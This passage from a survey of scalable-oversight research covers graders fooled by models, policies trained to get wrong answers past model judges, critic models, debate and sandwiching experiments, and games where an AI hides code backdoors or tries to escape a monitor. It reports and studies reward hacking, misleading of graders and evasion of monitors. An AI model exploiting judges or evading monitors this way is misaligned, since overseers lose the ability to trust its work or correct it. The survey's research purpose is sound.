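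The reply is right that, in ordinary practice, people often rate answers without the facts they need to judge them. In the human study from *RLHS* (2025), people played buyers in an online marketplace and rated the advice of AI models. Their satisfaction with a model trained by RLHF on immediate ratings dropped sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out. But the defence fits poorly with the original paper, which describes the task-specific proxy as an imitation of people who judged without a time limit. A developer would also probably consider it a bug if a reward model could not see the relevant document.

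The re-analysis has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They reran only one of the three settings, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They ran no new human study, so nobody knows what the graders' false positive rate would have been on the repaired policy. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user reactions, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

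The faults also make the probe's failure weaker evidence that a model can hide what it "knows". A probe can read out only what a model's activations contain. The vault puzzle assumes that the predictor tracks the diamond, but the activations of a policy that never received the end of a programming problem may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

None of this affects the "before" figures, which come from a small model before it was trained for approval with reinforcement learning. Experienced readers with the passage in front of them accepted 41 to 47% of its wrong answers, and programmers who could run the code accepted 30% of its wrong programs.

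### Short of information, or out of depth

A grader who is short of information would judge correctly if they had all of it or had an hour instead of three minutes, while a grader who is out of their depth would still be unable to tell. The faulty reward model was purely short of information, and the human graders were closer to that condition than to being out of their depth. They had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens is a little under 4,000 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. An earlier experiment on QuALITY, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), supports this. Unaided people under a time limit answered 49% of the questions correctly, against 66% for the model. Teams of people with no time limit did better than even people who had the model's help under a time limit.

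Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to studying graders who lack the knowledge to judge the answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each one eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half the answers were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

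The 25 people who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so their verdicts did little to separate the two. If a model gave wrong answers 10% of the time, about one in eleven of the answers that such graders accepted would still be wrong. Judges of strong models are often checking a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking GPT-4's answers, describes its judges as working with a system known to be right most of the time but not always.

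Other participants also read an explanation arguing for the answer, and they accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the difference between 54% and 58% could easily be chance. There is better evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept answers. Only arguments on both sides led them to accept more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones.

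Palod and colleagues also asked participants, before showing them each answer, whether they knew the solution. When shown only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they might solve the problem given more time were correct 47.4% of the time, and those who said they could not solve it, 46.7%. These last two groups roughly correspond to graders who are short of time and graders who lack the expertise, and neither did better than chance. So a developer who sees only that graders are doing badly cannot tell which condition they are in. The groups were small and people judged their own familiarity, but those limitations can't easily explain such a sharp drop from 80%.

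In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions with known answers to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so people would have caught less than a third of the model's errors by knowing the right answer. People did best against the model at spotting deception in Hidden Agenda, one of the nine question sets, where they got 50 of 60 items right and the model got 49. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they scored 44.3% and the model scored 68.2%.

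Xu and colleagues then used the model's stated confidence to send each question to either people or the model, whichever was more likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, so it gave little indication of which questions needed a person. The experiment tested how well people answer questions rather than how well they grade answers, and a person can sometimes reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The participants were members of the public, and specialists would presumably have done better on the science questions. The experiment also used only one model, and stronger ones have appeared since.

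The claim that capable systems outrun what people can validate requires graders who lack the ability to judge the outputs. If graders only lack information, developers can pay for more careful validation. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 for a wrong verdict on a reading answer and $3 for a right one. If they paid five times as much for fifteen minutes of work instead of three, careful verdicts on all 8,525 examples behind their task-specific proxy would cost between about $64,000 and $128,000. This is a small sum for a company that trains large models. If developers choose not to spend it, their proxy is validated only for what people can judge in a hurry. That is a real danger, but it has little to do with how capable the policy is.

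The claim also needs stronger evidence than Palod and colleagues could provide. Their participants could not reliably judge the outputs, but the examiners who set the problems could, as the answer key shows. The untimed readers behind QuALITY could also judge the answers to its questions. Whenever the key comes from human judgement, somebody could judge the outputs, so this kind of experiment can show that its own graders cannot judge them, but not that nobody can. Finding outputs that no human can grade would require a key that does not depend on anyone's ability to judge them, such as an experimental result or a formal proof.

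## Model judges in place of human ones

Experiments with human graders are slow, and researchers can't easily make the graders better or worse to see what changes. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge instead. They choose tasks that have an answer key, such as mathematics problems, train a model only on the judge's verdicts, and use the key to see when those verdicts stop matching the correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that anyone who had a key in practice would train on it, so a judge matters most where no key exists.

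Researchers can also freeze a model judge, so that any change in its error rate comes from the policy, and replace it with a stronger one while keeping everything else the same. Model judges are also easier to use at scale. A single training run in the experiments described next needed at least 9,600 verdicts, which would take a human grader 480 hours at three minutes each. However, a model judge resembles the policy it grades, and Kenton and colleagues note that people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

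### A judge that accepts more and more wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before the experiment, the model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 33% of 200 test problems, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 61%. Eight other models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, served as judges.

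The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution and had to say in one word whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly it leaned towards "yes", the higher the policy's reward. At each step the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training made solutions more likely if they scored above the average for their problem. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that, before training began, it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers.

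With the smaller policy and a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. By then, at least 66% of the answers were both wrong and accepted. Wang tried 12 combinations of judge and policy. Acceptance rose in all 11 for which he recorded it, while accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than four percentage points, about what chance could produce with 200 problems. Accuracy collapsed under some weak judges. With a judge of one billion parameters, the policy was right 2% of the time by step 150, and the judge accepted practically every answer.

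The answers the policies wrote during training did become more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case rising from 24% to 39% correct. But a policy draws its training answers at random from the many it might give, while Wang's test used only its most likely answer to each problem. When he examined four of these combinations, he found that training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more often, without detectably improving that answer.

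Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward, to check whether the policies were too small, or the training too short, for any reward to improve them. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Its flat accuracy when trained with the judges is therefore weak evidence against them, although its rising acceptance rate still shows that it learned to get wrong answers accepted.

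The wrong answers were fluently written and mostly contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step, in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. Length doesn't explain the judges' errors, because in nearly every combination the wrong answers they accepted were shorter on average than those they rejected.

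### The judge's skill or the gap

Researchers give two accounts of why judges fail. On the judge-skill account, a policy can fool a poor judge thoroughly but a good judge only a little, however capable the policy is. On the gap account, failure depends on how the judge's ability compares with the policy's, so a judge that is safe to use with today's policy may fail with a stronger one.

Wang measures the judges' skill by *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a right answer than to a wrong one, when both are picked at random from the policy's output. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. Before training, the judges' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

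In most of his combinations the judge was stronger than the policy, so he measures the gap as the judge's lead. The lead is logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] and accuracy is the share of problems the policy solves. For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the lead is logit(0.844) − logit(0.33), or about 2.4.

The last quantity is how deeply the policy fools the judge, measured as the increase in the false positive rate divided by the largest increase possible. If the rate rises from 27% to 86%, the depth is about 0.8. The table gives these figures for the Qwen2.5 judges in Wang's experiment.

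| Judge's parameters | Policy's parameters | AUC | Judge's lead | False positive rate, before → steps 101–150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 1.8 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 2.4 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 2.8 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.3 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 1.0 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 |
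| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 1.5 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 |

Only comparisons between policies can separate the two accounts. Within a single policy, the policy's accuracy is fixed, so the judge with the highest AUC also has the largest lead, and both accounts predict that it will do best. The 3-billion judge had a lead of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion judge had a lead of 1.5 over the larger one. The gap account therefore predicts that the 3-billion judge will hold out at least as long, but the depth reached one half after about 26 steps for the 3-billion judge and about 90 for the 7-billion judge. A second pair, which Wang had also picked in advance, gave the same result (19 steps against 37).

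Four judges each graded both policies, so we can also hold the judge fixed and change only the policy. Tripling the policy's size never increased the depth by much. Under the 3-billion judge, the larger policy reached less depth than the smaller one (0.65 against 0.82). Under the 7-billion judge, it reached slightly more, but that difference disappears once Wang corrects for right answers that his software had misread as wrong. Policy size also made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

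Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation of depth with the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), and its correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). So depth follows the judge's skill more clearly than the judge's lead. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and Wang says 12 combinations cannot formally separate the accounts. The correlations of AUC and lead with how soon a judge fails are both indistinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the same judges and policies appear in several combinations.

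AUC is also an imperfect measure of the judge. Two judges had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, about 0.70, yet the policy fooled one to a depth of 0.98 and the other to 0.80. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, presumably because a better solver makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Because AUC falls when the policy improves, it already includes some of the gap.

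Wang's work is a preprint, covers one set of school problems and uses two to four runs per combination. He reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the code, computed the statistics and drafted the paper under his direction, and that he checked the figures and the sampled answers himself. More important for the dispute, only one of his judges was smaller than the policy it graded. That judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the test problems and the policy solved 61%, so they were about equally good at the task. The policy fooled the smaller judge no sooner than it fooled a judge of the policy's own size, but the depths at which it fooled them were both close to the maximum, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

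### The case for the gap

Kenton and colleagues write that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and they studied that case with much larger models. Their policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of their competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it. When they trained the policy on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. When they trained it on the true answers, its accuracy reached 77%.

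The peak shows that a judge can teach a policy to solve more problems than the judge can solve itself. But the peak could be found only by checking against the answer key, so developers without one would not have known when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. Both accounts predict this, because a weaker judge has less skill and is also further behind the policy. *LM as RM*, a paper on using a language model as the reward model, runs into the same difficulty. It reports that a reward model must be sufficiently larger than the policy for training to succeed, but a larger reward model is usually a more skilled one too. To test the gap separately, researchers would have to change the policy and leave the judge alone, and Kenton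 and colleagues trained only one policy. (Their main subject is debate, in which a second player argues against each answer to help the judge.)

The most developed model of the gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have, and the difference between the ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning:

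P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here H and G are the two players' ratings at that game. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of language models play four different games and calculated the ratings from the results. They then compared these ratings with each model's ChatbotArena rating, which they used as a measure of overall ability.

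In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. Engels and colleagues estimate that when the Houdini is 400 points above the Guard in general ability, oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

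These figures make the gap sound decisive, but the gap alone does not determine them. Engels and colleagues fit straight lines to the ratings. If the Guard has general ability g and Houdini has general ability h, then

G = a + m × g
H = b + k × h
H − G = (b − a) + k × h − m × g

The result depends on the gap h − g alone only when the slopes m and k are equal. If k is zero, only the Guard's ability matters, which is the judge-skill account. In Debate and Wargames, the Guard's rating rose with general ability while Houdini's stayed roughly flat. In Mafia, both ratings rose, but the Guard's rose faster. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more from general ability, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

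The formula is therefore consistent with both accounts, and which one holds depends on the slopes, which differ from game to game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that ChatbotArena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability. Their Houdinis were also only prompted to deceive, whereas Wang's policies were trained over thousands of attempts against a single judge and kept whatever worked. A slope that is flat when a model is only asked to deceive may not stay flat under that kind of training.

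### Whether the judge works out its own answer

Neither account fully explains how a model with 7 billion parameters could accept 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The model can presumably add these numbers, but a judge that must reply in one word cannot write out the addition first.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen policy with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K against its own verdicts, in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A judge with 14 billion parameters helped only a little, accepting 57% of the policy's wrong answers before the training and 77% afterwards. Telling the original judge to recompute the answer left its false positive rate at 72%, but making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's cut the rate to 1.2%.

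That comparison used only 128 questions, but the difference is too large to be chance. The judge could solve 93% of the problems but was not using that ability. Something similar may be true of people, since participants in the entrance-exam study who said they knew the solution were far better judges than the rest.

Zhou also shows the limits of this remedy. If the judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of them, but 90% for one that solves 10%, which is little protection. On programming tasks, having the judge write its own program first helped the larger judges but hurt the smallest, whose programs were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that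 can be compared exactly, so it would work for a sum but not for a summary of an accident inquiry.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's overall accuracy before training was a poor predictor of whether a policy would exploit it. A good predictor was the judge's false positive rate on a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the policy already gave such answers.

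### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would train policies of many sizes against each of several judges, including policies far stronger than the judge. Using one family of models in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as both judges and policies would give 25 combinations, ranging from a judge more than 20 times larger than the policy to one more than 20 times smaller. If the judge's skill sets the limit, the depth for any one judge should stay roughly constant as the policy grows. If the gap between judge and policy sets it, the depth should increase as the policy grows, and combinations with the same gap should have similar depths regardless of model size.

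Wang's list of remaining work includes testing a judge smaller than the policy and from the same family, at least three sizes in two or more new families, and a second set of problems. His results also suggest other precautions. Researchers should measure each judge's skill on one fixed set of answers, because AUC on a policy's own answers changes with the policy. They should use judges accurate enough that failure has room to worsen, and in his experiment only the 7-billion-parameter judge was. They should also run a control on the true answers for each policy, to show that it had something to learn. At a small scale, this work takes little computing time. A new combination with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy took Wang between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on a high-end processor, though larger policies would take longer.

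### What each account implies for validation

If the judge's skill sets the limit, better judges extend the validated region, and a laboratory with a judge good enough for a task could keep using that judge as its policies improved. This would help human oversight, because people don't become better judges each time a developer releases a stronger model. But the judge would first have to be good enough, and late in Wang's training runs the 7-billion-parameter judge was accepting about half of wrong answers, while every other judge was accepting at least 76%.

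If the gap between judge and policy sets the limit, judges must improve as fast as policies. A judge validated against this year's policy would need testing again on next year's, and unaided people would fall further behind with each release. The experiments gave every policy problems of fixed difficulty, so they don't test how well a judge performs when stronger systems take on harder work.

Engels and colleagues analyse one way for judges to keep pace, *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose both slopes are 1 and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Overseeing a system 800 points stronger in one step leaves the Guard 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. Four steps of 200 points each have a 76% chance of success, or 33% overall. Eight steps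 give 27% overall, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the smaller gaps. These figures also depend on a model that passes inspection being fit to inspect the next one, so a single early mistake could spoil every later step.

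## Giving the grader AI help: critics and debate

Whether a person can check an output depends on the tools they may use, including AI systems. The first optimistic reply is that as AI systems improve, their work becomes harder to check, but they also become better at helping people check it, so the limit of human judgement can move.

People who cannot judge a whole summary can often judge a single criticism of it. Suppose a summary of a 900-page accident inquiry says that seven valves failed, but page 412 of the inquiry gives the number as seventeen. A reader with ten minutes would probably miss the mistake, but could confirm it in under a minute if a second AI system, a *critic*, pointed to page 412. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI developed a method that trains a critic on people's judgements of criticisms, then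 uses it to help people judge summaries. They compare this with the idea in computer science that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

This reasoning assumes that the flaw can be shown briefly, as the wrong number of valves can. But a summary can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence is accurate, and a reader might need most of the inquiry to see that. The critic also helps only if it finds and reports the flaw and the reader checks the report. One confirmed error shows that a summary is faulty, but a critic that finds no errors is reassuring only if somebody has measured how often it misses them.

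### Critics of summaries and of code

Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in summaries of longer passages. For half of the summaries, the labellers also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Alone, they found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries. With the critiques, they found fault with 78%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

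The labellers might have accepted bad criticisms. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The people who planted the flaws judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both conditions (73% without the critiques, 71% with them). The critiques therefore did help labellers find real flaws, but even with the critiques and no time limit, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

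Saunders and colleagues also had five models of increasing ability criticise their own summaries. Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. But stronger models also became better critics, which outweighed this effect, so the share of a model's own summaries for which it could write a helpful critique rose with its ability.

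If that trend held in general, AI help would keep pace with AI output. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental. It was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding long numbers and alphabetizing words. They also trained the models to imitate human examples and did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to write summaries that critics find hard to fault.

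One comparison relevant to the vault puzzle is between the critiques a model writes and its bare verdicts on whether a summary contains a flaw. The results suggested that even large models may recognise poor summaries without explaining what is wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models improved. Knowledge that a model does not put into words is of little use to a human grader, who can check an explanation but can only trust or distrust a bare verdict.

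In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the method to computer code with a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a code reviewer would. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed programs by hand and spent about fifty minutes on each. The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

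The critic also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did. A review that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by rewarding longer or shorter reviews, but they did not know which balance was best for training. Contractors who edited the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so in this task people contributed mainly by rejecting false claims.

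They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. But it suggests that some gold labels contain mistakes that people can recognise once they are pointed out.

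The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to. They also assumed, without testing, that better labels would produce a better policy. They note that a critic could introduce its own consistent errors into the labels, and a policy can learn errors of that kind.

### What laboratories report about AI reviewers

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic of this kind in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) attributes this to coding systems writing more code than people can thoroughly review. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said the AI reviewer read every change staff proposed to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

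Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar tool, which reported problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also said that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. The tool does not approve changes itself.

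These figures suggest that AI reviewers help with the quantity of output. But they come from companies describing their own tools, and they count the problems reviewers reported and how engineers responded. They do not measure how many bugs the reviewers missed or how much bad code still gets through. The 1% figure also depends on engineers checking the findings, since an engineer who accepts a finding without looking will not mark it as incorrect. Trębacz named over-reliance by developers as a new risk, along with the possibility that models learn to game the review.

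### Helping people who know less than the model

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a design for experiments on how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. This simulates supervising a system stronger than every human expert, except that in the real situation nobody could score the results this reliably.

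*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic, which used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants chatted freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while they answered multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level, and another answered reading questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each question.

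| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Average person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The average person using the model did better than either did alone, and the help closed more than half of the gap with the experts. Participants found ways to check the unreliable assistant's claims. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

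The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people in each group. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group whose unaided score was far higher than the others'. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a system on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Help also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The weighted vote assigned its maximum confidence of 99% to 84 MMLU answers, but only 81% of them were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they could not check.

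### Dividing the judgements between people and AI

Dividing judgements between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence gained Xu and colleagues almost nothing, but it has worked better in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Labels from high-quality human raters served as the correct answers.

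The AI fact-checker searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the majority verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average participant. Its confidence was the share of the 50 verdicts that agreed with the majority. On the 280 sentences (about 15% of the total) where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote on only these sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.15 × 10.8), to 89.3%.

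Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of help on the sentences that were hard for the fact-checker. The best was to show people the fact-checker's search results and selected evidence, without its reasoning or verdict. With this help, a majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The combination made about 30% fewer errors than the fact-checker alone.

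Showing people more of the fact-checker's output did not improve their accuracy overall. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided people on sentences where it was right and worse on sentences where it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

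The gain may be smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences. In a later round with more practised participants, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard ones, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3%.

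### Helpers that share the grader's or the policy's mistakes

Combining two judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Fact-checking may be a favourable case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for other tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so that each could correct the other. They assembled 3,957 questions about topics such as deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans, and collected answers from 416 people. The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of all the questions, the majority answer was right and Sonnet was wrong.

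People made these corrections less often when they had AI help. In one version, they chose between up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet answered wrongly in a separate test, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. With help, they did 7.3 points better on questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, gave similar results. The comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for all of the difference.

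This is a serious problem for AI assistance, because human graders are there to catch what the AI gets wrong. Measuring only overall accuracy can hide the problem. It differed by just 0.8 points between people with Sonnet's suggestions and people without them, even though people had lost nearly half of their ability to correct Sonnet's errors.

Replacing the person with a second model does not solve the problem, because models tend to make similar mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, even though they come from different companies, and 0.41 between people and a model. If someone could always choose the right answer whenever either judge had it, Sonnet and Gemini together would score 74.9%, while people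 paired with one of the models would do modestly better, at 78.1 to 79.1%.

Trębacz said that OpenAI's code-writing and code-reviewing models are both part of Codex. Their errors may well overlap more than those of models from two companies. Training could then increase the overlap. If developers reward a policy whenever the helper finds no fault, the policy will tend to learn the mistakes that the helper overlooks, as Wang's policies did with model judges.

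### Debate between a proposer and a critic

A critic with a reason to attack an answer might do better than one that only assists the grader. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to refute, so honest arguments tend to win. The judge would not need to know as much as the debaters, because each debater would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But a judge who cannot follow the dispute may side with whichever debater sounds better.

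*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes how early results on debate differed. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not see, but helped less when the judges could read it. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects, or none, on tasks where the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters passing on information, and that part of the benefit does not show that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

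Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case. Their judges saw the full problem and proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then argued before a weaker judge. They mainly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed. The proposer and critic only had to argue for conclusions they had reached themselves, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline than in some earlier experiments. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids.

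The researchers measured judges by *macro-F1*. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two results. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The measure penalises a judge that just agrees with the proposer.

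| Task | Debaters (share they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
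| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, it reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 points and left its rate of rejecting correct answers roughly unchanged. This matters for training because a policy learns to give wrong answers when the judge accepts them. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, which had improved its verdicts under consultancy. On the programming problems, debate still did better when the judge had two independent consultants to match debate's extra computing.

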